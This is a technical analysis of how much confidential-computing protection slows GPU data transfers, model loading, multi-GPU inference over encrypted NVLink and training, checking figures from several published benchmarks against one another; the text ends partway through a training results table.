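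Protection cuts the B300's loading rate from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, so a terabyte of weights takes about 90 seconds to reach the GPU instead of 18. Transfers back to the CPU slow down about as much, from 57 to 12 gigabytes per second. With protection, Yin and Wang measured nearly the same rate on the RTX Pro 6000 and 10 gigabytes per second on an H200, so GPU speed doesn't set the limit. Small copies are much slower. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid reached 9.6 gigabytes per second with 64-megabyte copies but only 0.13 with 4-kilobyte copies.

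Programmers often spread transfers over several streams, which are queues of work for the GPU. In confidential mode this doesn't raise the transfer rate, which stayed at about 5 gigabytes per second on the RTX Pro 6000 however many streams the test used. Adding contexts does raise it. A context is the private state that a program sets up on a GPU, and most programs have only one. With 24 contexts, the total rate rose from 5 to 35 gigabytes per second. On the B300, several processes with one context each reached 34 gigabytes per second to the GPU and 40 from it, about two-thirds of the unprotected rate. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) explains that the number of contexts is limited because the GPU supports only so many secure copy channels.

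The two teams disagree about what limits the transfer speed of a single context. Asad and Grunseid attribute the limit to encryption, because the one CPU core doing the encryption can handle at most 13.9 gigabytes per second and was about 77% busy during transfers of nearly 10 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang attribute it to the copy channels, because switching off the CPU's widest encryption instructions reduced their speed by only 3.4%. But their test started from 40 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, which is more than one context can carry, so it probably used several and the result may not apply to a single context.

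Older results suggest that encryption causes the slowdown. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, measured a top transfer speed of 3.03 gigabytes per second on an H100, just below the 3.36 gigabytes per second that one core of their CPU could encrypt. NVIDIA recommends version 3.5 or newer of the encryption library OpenSSL, which uses faster CPU instructions. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, so its higher speed probably comes mostly from newer CPUs and software.

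### Why one paper gives both 10 and 3.5 gigabytes per second

Asad and Grunseid report two speeds for protected transfers to the GPU. The first, about 10 gigabytes per second, comes from large copies in one context on one GPU. The second is 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. It appears beside tests on four GPUs, but they don't explain how they measured it. Moving a terabyte takes under two minutes at 10 gigabytes per second and almost five minutes at 3.5.

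The type of CPU memory could explain part of the gap. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that protection slowed transfers from pinned memory from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, but slowed transfers from ordinary memory only from 19.2 to 15.0. Ordinary memory is too slow to reach 51.6 even without protection, so the test behind the lower figure probably used pinned memory. Nvidia's software also handles the two types differently. According to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, the CUDA library encrypts data from ordinary memory itself but passes pinned memory to a separate driver that can move data page by page.

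Memory type alone doesn't determine the transfer rate, though. Yang and colleagues found both types equally slow on their H100, and Verma and Drean's range for pinned memory includes a rate of 10. The number of GPUs in the virtual machine may also matter, as it does for kernel submissions. For now, an operator has to time both types on the actual server.

Moving data page by page slows a program far more when the program depends on it during computation. With unified memory, the GPU fetches each page from the CPU only when it needs it. Yang and colleagues tested this on standard GPU benchmarks, mostly scientific and graph programs. GPU routines took about 5 times as long with unified memory alone, and 189 times as long with both unified memory and confidential mode, as they did in unprotected programs that copied their data in advance.

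### Swapping several models on one GPU

A server that takes turns running different models has to make a bulk transfer each time it switches. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on one H100, with only one model on the GPU at a time. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and each answer was 50 tokens long. Requests had to finish within 40, 60 or 80 seconds, which suits background jobs such as reading invoices better than live chat. The requests arrived at irregular intervals, in bursts separated by idle periods, or at a rate that gradually rose and fell, with the same average rate in all three patterns.

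Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. The traffic pattern made little difference, although bursts slowed both servers slightly. Once a model was running, it processed requests at the same speed in both modes, so the loss came from loading. The server with confidential mode finished 50% of requests within 40 seconds, compared with 70% for the server without it. When the limit was 80 seconds, both finished more than 90%.

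In both modes, waiting for a batch of the most efficient size gave the highest throughput, while smaller batches sized to match the arrival rate gave shorter waits.

This design makes loading unusually important. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time answering requests, because the answers were short and models were swapped often. The three models together take up only about 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, so an operator could probably have kept them all loaded, with less room for large batches. The measured loss is more relevant to servers whose models don't fit in GPU memory together.

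### Loading a 120-billion-parameter model

Yin and Wang timed how long a confidential GPU takes to load GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights fill 63 gigabytes in 15 files. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, and their fastest loader took 8.4 seconds. They call this a 34-fold slowdown, but every run had confidential mode on, so the ratio compares only the two loaders. They give no loading time with it off.

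| Loader, always with confidential mode on | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
| fastsafetensors | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
| Pool of eight contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
| Pool created in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

The transfer itself accounts for little of the original 287 seconds, because 63 gigabytes can cross in under 6 seconds at 11 gigabytes per second. The default loader reads and unpacks the files, stages the data and sends it through one context, mostly in sequence. Using eight threads let the CPU prepare several parts at once, which saved 230 seconds even though extra threads don't speed up the encrypted transfers. Switching to fastsafetensors, a library designed for faster loading, saved another 20 seconds.

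The context pool runs the transfers themselves in parallel. Each of eight workers sends part of the model through its own context, and copies within the GPU then put the parts together. But contexts are slow to set up in confidential mode. Creating eight took 5.2 seconds, removing them took 3.9, and reserving memory took 0.3. A version that created a new context for each file took 254 seconds, hardly better than the default. Reusing the same eight contexts cut the time to 20 seconds.

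For the last improvement, the server creates the contexts before it reads the weights and removes them in the background afterwards. This moves the set-up work out of the measured loading time but doesn't eliminate it, so an operator gets the full benefit only when the server can prepare in advance. The loader moves 63 gigabytes in 8.4 seconds, or 7.6 gigabytes per second. That is less than a quarter of the 34 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured as the top rate for several processes, although they say the loader approaches that rate. Something other than the encrypted path probably still takes most of the time.

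### Restoring a KV cache

When GPU memory fills up, a server can move parts of the KV cache to CPU memory and restore them later. Yin and Wang tested this with a 3B model on a B300, in a workload where each request restored 1.1 gibibytes of cached prompt. Confidential mode raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, an increase of 131%. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, the increase was 43%.

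The lower transfer rate accounts for only a small part of this delay. At the measured rates, the cached prompt takes about 21 milliseconds to cross without protection and 105 with it, a difference of 84 milliseconds out of the 530 added. Yin and Wang attribute the delay to large restores competing with the scheduler's small copies for the same channel. Turning off asynchronous scheduling, the setting that also slowed decoding, cut the time to 413 milliseconds, 2% more than on an unprotected server with normal settings.

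Another remedy is to move less data. By default, vLLM copied far more of the cache to CPU memory than it brought back. Yin and Wang changed the policy to store only blocks that had appeared at least twice. On the RTX Pro 6000, this cut the stored data from 2.3 gibibytes to 2.3 megabytes and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds, with confidential mode on in both cases. The server may have to process a prompt again the second time it appears, so the policy works best when many requests share the same prompt.

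### Encrypting data before the GPU needs it

In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to hide the time spent on encryption. Using an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, they studied models that had to swap data constantly. One was OPT-66B, which needs 132 gigabytes, so the serving program FlexGen keeps some of its layers in CPU memory and sends them to the GPU as needed. Confidential mode cut FlexGen's throughput by 83% to 88%, a slowdown factor of up to 8.5. A 30B model fitted on the GPU but had to swap its KV cache, and its performance fell by 33% to 53%.

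These swaps are easy to predict. FlexGen sends layers in a fixed order, and vLLM usually restores the most recently removed cache first. PipeLLM uses the history of transfers to guess which block comes next, and encrypts it on other CPU threads while the GPU is still computing. The encrypted block stays in private memory until the program requests it. If the program changes the data before then, PipeLLM detects the change and doesn't send the outdated version.

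Encrypting data in advance is difficult because each encrypted block works only at one position in the running count that guards against repeated messages. Small transfers also advance the count, and PipeLLM can't predict exactly how many will come before the block is sent. It therefore encrypts each block for a slightly later position, then sends one-byte dummy messages until the count catches up. If the count has already passed that position, PipeLLM has to encrypt the block again.

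PipeLLM reduced the throughput loss to less than 19.6% across the tests, and to between 5% and 14% for the 30B model with a swapped cache. When Tan and colleagues made every prediction of the order fail, performance dropped by only 8.3%. The dummy messages let an observer tell when the server is swapping, and the security consequences of that are unclear.

The worst losses in these tests are now mostly outdated. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold OPT-66B without swapping, and its encrypted path carries about 11 gigabytes per second instead of the 5.8 that Tan and colleagues measured. Yin and Wang also argue that the copy channels, which PipeLLM doesn't change, are now the scarce resource, but PipeLLM's results suggest otherwise for large copies. With encryption done in advance, the H100 could receive about 40 gigabytes per second, close to what a B300 reaches with several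 contexts.

Early encryption might therefore still make large, predictable transfers about three times as fast on current hardware. This is an estimate because Tan and colleagues tested only the H100, and their code intercepts calls inside Nvidia's CUDA library that newer versions may handle differently. Early encryption also wouldn't speed up the small copies that slow ordinary decoding, because PipeLLM doesn't change how those are handled.

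### Which deployments move data often

Operators who host many small models often face these delays, because each model has too few users to justify a GPU of its own. Services that start new servers when demand rises also face them, and users may be waiting while the model loads. If a server reloads GPT-OSS-120B every ten minutes, loading takes almost half of that time with the default loader and 1.4% with the fastest one. Long shared prompts, such as a manual that many users ask about, cause repeated restores when the GPU can't hold all the cached data.

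A server that keeps one large model loaded for days rarely incurs these delays. Even a 287-second load, done once a day, takes only 0.3% of the server's time. Asad and Grunseid therefore advise operators to keep both weights and KV cache on the GPU, and to avoid designs that leave part of the model in CPU memory. NVIDIA's benchmark of patched SGLang covers only steady serving, so it excludes model-loading time.

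## What does encrypting the links between GPUs in one server cost when serving a model?

With patched software, confidential mode reduces the throughput of a large model on eight Blackwell GPUs by about 3% when answers are long and by up to 14% when they are short. Encryption reduces the bandwidth between the GPUs by 11% to 18%, but published measurements suggest that this causes only part of the throughput loss. An operator could lose more throughput than these figures show, because confidential mode also rules out a faster way of combining data across GPUs, which Nvidia's baseline may not have used.

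### Why the GPUs exchange data constantly

A model with 397 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least three B200s just to hold its weights. Operators also split smaller models across several GPUs to get faster answers, because the GPUs can then read the weights in parallel.

Tensor parallelism creates the most frequent traffic, because the GPUs must add up their partial results before they can continue. Each layer needs two all-reduces, one after attention and one after the rest of the layer, as Verma and Drean explain. A 60-layer model therefore needs about 120 all-reduces per decode step. If a step takes 20 milliseconds, the GPUs exchange data about every 170 microseconds.

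In decode, each request adds only one token per step, so the messages between GPUs are small and the delay in starting each exchange matters most. In prefill, processing a 4,096-token prompt sends about 4,000 times as much data through each layer as one decode step for the same request, so bandwidth matters more.

Expert parallelism uses all-to-all exchanges to send tokens to their experts and return the results. Data parallelism needs almost no exchange when serving, because each copy of the model handles its own requests.

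### From plaintext on Hopper to encryption on Blackwell

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which Nvidia calls Protected PCIe, leaves NVLink unencrypted. When it announced the mode, Nvidia said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The confidential virtual machine also includes the four switches that connect the GPUs, and attestation covers them too.

Someone with physical access to the server could therefore read the traffic between GPUs. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms this but argues the attack would be difficult. The attacker would need an analyser for a proprietary link and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. The reply calls the design an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

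Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic. These run at or near the link's full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Software support came later than the hardware. In August 2025, NVIDIA's driver notes listed the B200's confidential mode with one GPU per virtual machine. A user in the same thread later reported eight B200s running with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

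Blackwell also lets an operator divide a server between customers. Yin and Wang found that the host of a B300 server could create confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, whereas Protected PCIe gives one customer the whole server. Two GPUs in such a group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times the rate of the encrypted path from the CPU. Yin and Wang did not measure the same link without encryption. They also point out that customers can't use attestation to check either the routing tables that determine where their traffic goes or the host software that programs the switches.

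### How much slower the encrypted link is

Asad and Grunseid compared the link's bandwidth with and without protection on four B200s. With protection, transfers by the GPUs' dedicated copy engines lost 11% to 12% of their bandwidth, and transfers by the GPUs' main processors lost 18%.

Collective operations slowed by a similar amount. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, and all-to-all bandwidth from 149 to 130. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both, but their figures work out to 16% and 13%, or slowdown factors of 1.19 and 1.15. They argue that collectives lose less than plain copies because pipelining hides some of the delay. At 16%, the all-reduce lost more than copies made by the copy engines, which weakens this argument.

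Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, about four times as long. Verma and Drean measured a similar delay on B300s, where confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange of up to a megabyte. Large transfers on the B300s kept 89% of their bandwidth.

Encryption probably doesn't cause most of this fixed delay. Verma and Drean measured an extra 9 to 13 microseconds per exchange on H200s, which don't encrypt NVLink. They attribute the delay to bookkeeping by the GPU's security firmware and expect software can do little to reduce it. However, the delay is close to the 12 microseconds that confidential mode adds to a kernel submission. If each exchange in their tests started with a separate command from the CPU, they may have measured the submission delay again.

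Serving results support that explanation. In a test on eight B200s with one request at a time, an unprotected server running a 229-billion-parameter model produced a token every 5.8 milliseconds. If each token requires about 100 exchanges, an extra 11 microseconds per exchange would reduce throughput by 16%. The protected server was 2% faster, a difference within measurement noise. Asad and Grunseid had recorded the decode step as a CUDA graph, so the CPU didn't have to submit each exchange separately.

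### A 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs and on four

The model in that test was MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 6 billion of its parameters for each token. Asad and Grunseid ran it with patched SGLang and tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs. Their main test used 32 simultaneous requests, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. In each of two sessions, they ran the test five times with protection and five times without, and found a loss of 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in the other.

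The loss was much larger for short answers. It was 14.4% with 256 output tokens, 10.1% with 512 and 7.0% with 1,024. The number of users mattered less. The loss was around zero for one to eight requests and rose to 5.4% for 64 and 128. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 16 requests, there was no measurable loss.

Every test except the main one was run only once, and the results are noisy. Two of the single-run series include the main test's combination of prompt, answer and load, and they show losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. Asad and Grunseid use the 1.1% figure when they describe the loss as falling from 14% to about 1% as answers get longer. The main test's repeated runs put the lower end of that range at about 3%.

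On four GPUs, the loss in the main test was 1.5%, again measured over repeated runs. Asad and Grunseid attribute the improvement to the smaller amount of encrypted traffic. Each GPU also does twice as much computing between exchanges, so any fixed delay takes up a smaller share of the time.

The number of GPUs per copy of the model affects throughput far more than encryption does. The protected four-GPU server produced 2,420 tokens per second, about 96% as many as the protected eight-GPU server. With 64 requests, an operator with eight GPUs could run two four-GPU copies and produce about 4,840 tokens per second, while a single copy on all eight reached 3,943.

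Verma and Drean also found that splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces the loss. They ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on B300s with unpatched vLLM. With one request at a time, throughput fell 41% on four GPUs and 54% on eight. With 128 requests, it fell 27% and 32%. These figures are a poor measure of the encrypted link's effect because they include delays from the blocked copies and slow submissions of unpatched software.

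### How much of the loss comes from encryption?

Asad and Grunseid attribute most of the remaining loss on patched servers to encrypted all-reduces during prefill. Prefill happens once per request, which would explain why the percentage loss is smaller for long answers. We can check this by using their throughput figures to calculate how long each server takes to produce 32 complete answers.

| Prompt / answer tokens | Tokens per second, unprotected | Tokens per second, protected | Throughput loss | Added time per 32 requests |
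|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 / 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 1,024 / 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 / 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 1,024 / 2,048, first repeated session | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.95 s |
| 512 / 512 | 2,171 | 2,010 | 7.4% | 0.60 s |
| 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,413 | 2,320 | 3.9% | 0.55 s |

With the shortest answers, 32 requests take 4.82 seconds without protection and 5.63 with it. The general cost rule has one term for slower transfers and one for fixed delays. If slower transfers caused the whole difference, then with the measured all-reduce factor of 1.19:

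0.81 seconds = exposed transfer time × (1.19 − 1)

The exposed transfer time would be about 4.3 seconds, or nearly nine-tenths of the unprotected run. With the slowest bandwidth result, a factor of 1.22, it would still be about three-quarters. Either share would leave the GPUs very little time to compute, so fixed delays probably account for a large part of the loss.

The added time hardly changes with the length of the answer, which fits a delay that occurs once per request. But it doesn't grow with the length of the prompt either. Processing a 4,096-token prompt sends eight times as much data through the all-reduces as processing a 512-token prompt, yet the added time was about the same. With 32,000-token prompts, encrypting prefill traffic should have caused one of the largest delays, but Asad and Grunseid measured no delay.

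A fixed delay of roughly 20 to 30 milliseconds per request fits these results better. Slow kernel submissions could cause it. With eight GPUs in the virtual machine, each submission takes about 28 microseconds longer than on a single unprotected GPU, so about 900 submissions per request would add 25 milliseconds. Verma and Drean report that a prefill step can involve hundreds to thousands of submissions. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has counted the submissions in this test.

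The cause matters because Asad and Grunseid treat the remaining loss as a hardware limit, but if submissions cause much of it, better software could reduce it further. Their evidence is that protected GPUs were busier than unprotected ones, and they attribute the extra busy time to encryption. But a GPU also counts as busy while it waits for another GPU during a collective operation, so the extra time could also be spent waiting.

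### Long prompts and the choice of parallelism

Prompt length had opposite effects in two further tests by Asad and Grunseid. One ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with each layer's attention split between pairs of GPUs. The other ran Qwen3.5 397B on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism. Each GPU handled attention for its own requests, and only the experts were spread across the GPUs. Both tests used 32 simultaneous requests and 256-token answers.

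| Prompt length | MiniMax, attention split in two: loss | Added time per 32 requests | Qwen, no tensor parallelism: loss | Added time per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

With tensor parallelism, every prompt token goes through an encrypted all-reduce in every layer. When answers stay short, the server also spends a larger share of its time in prefill as prompts get longer. Messages in prefill are large and the GPUs have to wait for them, so the overall loss rises towards the higher loss in prefill.

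Without tensor parallelism, attention needs no exchange between GPUs. Tokens cross the link only to reach their experts and return. A longer prompt mostly adds computation inside each GPU, and a growing share of it is attention because each token is compared with more earlier tokens. Fixed delays therefore become a smaller share of the total. They still matter for shorter prompts, which is why the Qwen model lost 11% at 4,000 tokens. Asad and Grunseid think the slower small writes especially harm the traffic between experts.

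The pattern makes sense, but the two tests also differ in the model, the number of GPUs and the precision of the weights, so they don't isolate the effect of parallelism. The MiniMax result on eight GPUs is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because that test used more tensor parallelism, yet 32,000-token prompts caused no measurable loss. Its longer answers would make the delay a smaller share of the total time but not remove it. At the rate measured on four GPUs, 16 such requests would add about 1.5 seconds to a 28-second run, a loss of roughly 5%.

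Software settings may explain the difference. For the two parallelism tests, Asad and Grunseid turned off overlap scheduling and the CUDA graphs used in prefill, which were both on in the eight-GPU test. Without those graphs, a long prompt processed in several parts needs more separate commands. Running one model in both layouts with the same settings would show how much of the growth comes from encrypted traffic.

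### Nvidia's figures and the loss of multicast

Losses were also small in Nvidia's benchmark of Qwen3.5 397B on a B300 server with patched SGLang. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens, throughput per GPU fell by 2.0% to 7.5% at loads of 4 to 256 requests. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it fell by 1.0% to 3.6%. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen combinations of prompt length and load reached that level, and the average loss was just under 4%. The published set-up omits how many GPUs shared the model and how Nvidia divided it among them.

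These figures depend on how the unprotected GPUs communicated. With eight GPUs, a ring all-reduce takes 14 steps. NVLink switches can reduce the number of steps with multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers it to all the others. The switch can also add up the values itself, a feature called NVLink SHARP. In a description of its TensorRT-LLM software, NVIDIA reports that an all-reduce using multicast takes two steps for any number of GPUs and can be nearly three times as fast as a ring.

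Confidential mode blocks multicast on Blackwell because the switches are outside the protected area and receive only encrypted values, which they can't add up. On Hopper, the switches are inside the protected area and handle unencrypted data, so multicast still works. Verma and Drean expect that Nvidia can fix slow kernel submissions, but they consider the loss of multicast more permanent because it results from the design. The loss mainly affects tensor parallelism, since multicast helps little with the all-to-all exchanges between experts.

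In May 2026, gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* attributed a 61% regression to the missing multicast when serving Qwen3.5 397B, the model Nvidia tested, with SGLang. The article is an AI-generated summary of a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, which the research firm SemiAnalysis had publicised. The article doesn't give the load, the number of GPUs or the software version, and it reports no reply from Nvidia. The figure is worth following up but can't be used as a measurement. Verda sells confidential computing, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

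Even if the 61% figure is right, multicast may explain only part of the loss. Unpatched SGLang lost up to 39% on a single B200, where there is no traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid also mention developers' reports of losses between 40% and 87% at high load on other models, which they link to blocked copies. A 61% loss falls within that range. If "61%" means that the work took 61% longer, the throughput loss is 38%, about the same as the largest loss on the single GPU.

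Software has since removed part of the problem. SGLang can combine an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it in one GPU routine, but that routine required a multicast work area. Confidential mode blocks multicast, so SGLang ran the operations separately, which is slower. By June 2026, Nvidia had written a patch that uses ordinary shared GPU memory instead, and Nvidia's benchmark includes it. Asad and Grunseid made the same change. The block on multicast is a design choice that no patch can fix, but gentic.news describes the whole regression that way, even though some of the resulting slowdown can be patched. We don't know how much speed this patch would recover in Verda's test.

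The baseline for Nvidia's patched results is still in question because, according to a note in the benchmark, it ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option. Symmetric memory gives the GPUs matching buffers that their routines can use to communicate directly, without waiting for the CPU to start each exchange. According to Nvidia's description of its communication library, routines that communicate this way need such buffers, and one of their modes uses hardware multicast.

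The option is off by default in SGLang, and Nvidia's baseline matches those default settings. However, some public benchmark scripts for the B300, including one for this model, switch it on, and an operator trying to get the most from an unprotected server might do the same.

It is reasonable to infer that such an operator would lose more than Nvidia reported. Suppose the option made the unprotected server 10% faster and didn't help the protected one. A reported loss of 7.5% would then become 15.9%, and a loss of 2% would become 10.9%. The 10% is hypothetical, and the real effect could be close to zero if Nvidia divided the model mainly by experts and requests. The option might also help the protected server, because some routines that use symmetric memory don't need multicast.

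Asad and Grunseid also don't list symmetric memory among their recommended settings, so their 3% figure may understate the loss for the same reason. The missing comparison is between the fastest unprotected and fastest protected configurations on the same server.

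## How much does encryption slow training?

In published tests on real confidential hardware with eight GPUs, training steps took 11% to 48% longer with protection on. The slowdown was much larger in older research by Lee and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A year later, Asad and Grunseid trained much larger models on eight B200s, and each step took only 11% to 13% longer in their main configurations.

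The results differ so much mainly because Lee and colleagues emulated the encrypted links with their own code, which was far slower than Blackwell's dedicated circuits. Their models and batch sizes also increased the effect of the slow encryption on training time.

### Counting the encryption in a ring all-reduce

Lee and colleagues studied data parallelism, in which the GPUs add up their gradients at every training step, by default with a ring all-reduce.

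With four GPUs, each one splits its gradients into four pieces. In each of the first three steps, it sends one piece to the next GPU in the ring, receives a different piece from the previous GPU, and adds that to its own version of the same piece. Each GPU then holds the complete sum of one piece. Three more steps pass these sums around the ring until every GPU has all four. For n GPUs, building the sums takes n − 1 steps and distributing them takes another n − 1.

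With encrypted links, each GPU has to encrypt the piece it sends and decrypt the piece it receives. A GPU that only passes on a finished sum still has to decrypt it and encrypt it again for the next neighbour. Each GPU therefore performs two cryptographic operations in each of the 2(n − 1) steps.

One training step usually contains many all-reduces. PyTorch, the software in this study, collects gradients in "buckets" and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, while the GPU is still computing the remaining gradients. If a training step contains k all-reduces, then:

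operations per GPU = k × 2(n − 1) × 2 = 4k(n − 1)

GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, so the count on four GPUs is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. ResNet-50, a much smaller image model, needed five, for a count of 60. Without protection, GPT-2-XL's all-reduces took at most 2.6% of the step because most of the traffic overlapped with computation. With the emulated encryption, they took almost all of the step.

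### Why the emulation was so slow

Lee and colleagues had no Nvidia driver for using several GPUs together in confidential mode, so they ran their own encryption routines on the GPUs' general-purpose processors. Their check on a single real GPU couldn't measure how fast a real encrypted link would be.

A rough calculation shows that their routines were slow. On two GPUs, unprotected steps took between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, depending on the model. Even if GPT-2-XL took only 0.2 seconds, a 41.6-fold slowdown would add about 8 seconds per step, or nearly 5 milliseconds for each of the 1,704 operations. Each operation handled about 11 megabytes, which would cross the encrypted link between B200s in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

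Part of the slowdown comes from calculating the tag that exposes tampering. A GPU can encrypt many blocks of data at once, but the standard method for calculating the tag processes them in order. Lee and colleagues split the calculation into as many as 65,536 parallel chains. Even so, the routines took almost as long for a small exchange as for a larger one. When the size of each exchange grew from 44 to 123 megabytes, the time spent on cryptography rose by only 8%.

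Because size mattered so little, the slowdown depended mainly on the number of operations. Going from two GPUs to four tripled both the number of operations and the time spent on encryption. On eight GPUs, the average slowdown was 16-fold, and GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long, which is worse than the paper's 41.6-fold figure.

Hardware encryption should scale much better. Adding GPUs to the ring increases the number of steps but also makes each piece smaller. If the gradients take up S bytes, each of the 2(n − 1) steps sends S/n bytes:

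data encrypted per GPU = 2S × (n − 1)/n

The amount of data is 1.5S on four GPUs and 1.75S on eight, and it never exceeds 2S. If the time encryption adds is proportional to the amount of data, going from four GPUs to eight raises it by 17%, while the number of operations rises by 133%.

Real hardware also adds a fixed delay to each exchange, which Verma and Drean put at 10 to 15 microseconds. GPT-2-XL's 142 all-reduces contain 852 ring steps on four GPUs. Even if every ring step incurred the full 15 microseconds, the delay would add only about 13 milliseconds, or 6% of a 0.2-second training step.

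The 41.6-fold figure is a poor estimate for an operator who buys Hopper or Blackwell chips, because neither handles NVLink traffic the way the emulation did. The figure shows what could happen if the GPU's general processors had to do the encryption.

### The effect of small batches

Small batches made the GPT-2 results worse. A GPU exchanges the same amount of gradient data however many examples it has processed. Because memory was limited, Lee and colleagues used only one example per GPU for the two GPT-2 models, so each GPU did very little computing before it had to exchange about 6 gigabytes of gradients.

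If each GPU processed 100 times as many examples before exchanging gradients, the slowdown would fall from 41.6-fold to about 1.4-fold, even with the slow emulated encryption. This assumes that the added encryption time stays the same and that computing time grows in proportion to the number of examples. Developers can process more examples between exchanges without more memory by adding up the gradients from several small batches.

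The other models used larger batches, with 128 examples per GPU for the BERT language models and 1,024 for the image models. They slowed down much less. ResNet-50, for example, took 3.29 times as long on four GPUs. Large batches of images add some encryption between CPU and GPU, which took up 6% to 9% of the image models' protected running time on two GPUs. Text is much smaller, so this encryption adds very little time for language models.

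The average of 8.68 can't be an ordinary mean, because six results that include one of 41.6 and none below 3.29 must average at least 9.7. A geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, would fit the reported results. If the average is geometric, the four models other than GPT-2 slowed down about fourfold.

### Larger buckets and sharded training

If encryption delays each exchange by about the same amount whatever its size, making fewer, larger exchanges should reduce the total delay. Lee and colleagues did this by changing PyTorch's bucket size for GPT-2-XL. The first four columns below come from their two-GPU test, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplication.

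| Bucket setting | Size of each exchange | Exchanges per step | Relative cost of each | Relative total cost | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 | 6.4 GB |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 | 6.0 GB |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 | 6.4 GB |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 | 3.9 GB |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 | 6.9 GB |

The 400-megabyte bucket size worked best, cutting the cryptographic overhead by 90%. Larger buckets take longer to fill, so less traffic can overlap with computation, but here the time saved on cryptography was much greater than the time lost. Lee and colleagues report that protected training still took 1.62 times as long as unprotected training on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four.

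Those remaining slowdowns may be too low. The same paper reports that larger buckets made protected training on four GPUs 7.31 times as fast. Dividing the original slowdown of 41.6 by 7.31 gives 5.7, not 3.03. The two figures would agree if larger buckets had also made the unprotected baseline almost twice as slow, but the paper says that baseline used the default bucket size. The 400-megabyte row is also odd because its nine exchanges carry much less data in total than the exchanges in the other rows. Carrying 6.4 gigabytes would take about 15 exchanges, which would make the total overhead slightly higher than at 800 megabytes.

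With encryption on, an all-reduce arranged as a tree took 1.81 times as long on average as one arranged as a ring. In a tree, GPUs pass their gradients up to a root and receive the sums back down. The tree is slower because GPUs in the middle have to decrypt data from two others before they can send anything on.

Encryption slowed sharded data parallelism much less. This method divides the weights among the GPUs, which gather the weights they need before computing and afterwards keep only their own share of the gradients. It is more relevant to large models because no GPU has to hold the whole model. Training GPT-2-XL this way on two GPUs took 21% longer with the emulated encryption. With default buckets, also on two GPUs, encryption had taken up over 93% of the running time, which implies at least a 14-fold slowdown.

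The smaller number of exchanges explains the improvement better than the smaller amount of data in each exchange, which is Lee and colleagues' explanation. Sharding normally increases the total traffic, because the GPUs have to gather weights as well as combine gradients. But sharded training needed only five collective operations per step, compared with 142 all-reduces, so it mostly avoided the fixed overhead that made the emulation slow.

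### Training on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid used Megatron-core, Nvidia's software for training large models, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They trained a dense model with 41 billion parameters, split by tensor parallelism, and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion, split by expert parallelism. For the dense model, they compared 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers and can run faster.

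| Model | Step time, unprotected | Step time, protected | Trillion operations per second, unprotected / protected | Slowdown factor | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 627 / 550 | 1.13 | 11.7% |
| 41B dense, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 600 / 480 | 1.24 | 19.4% |
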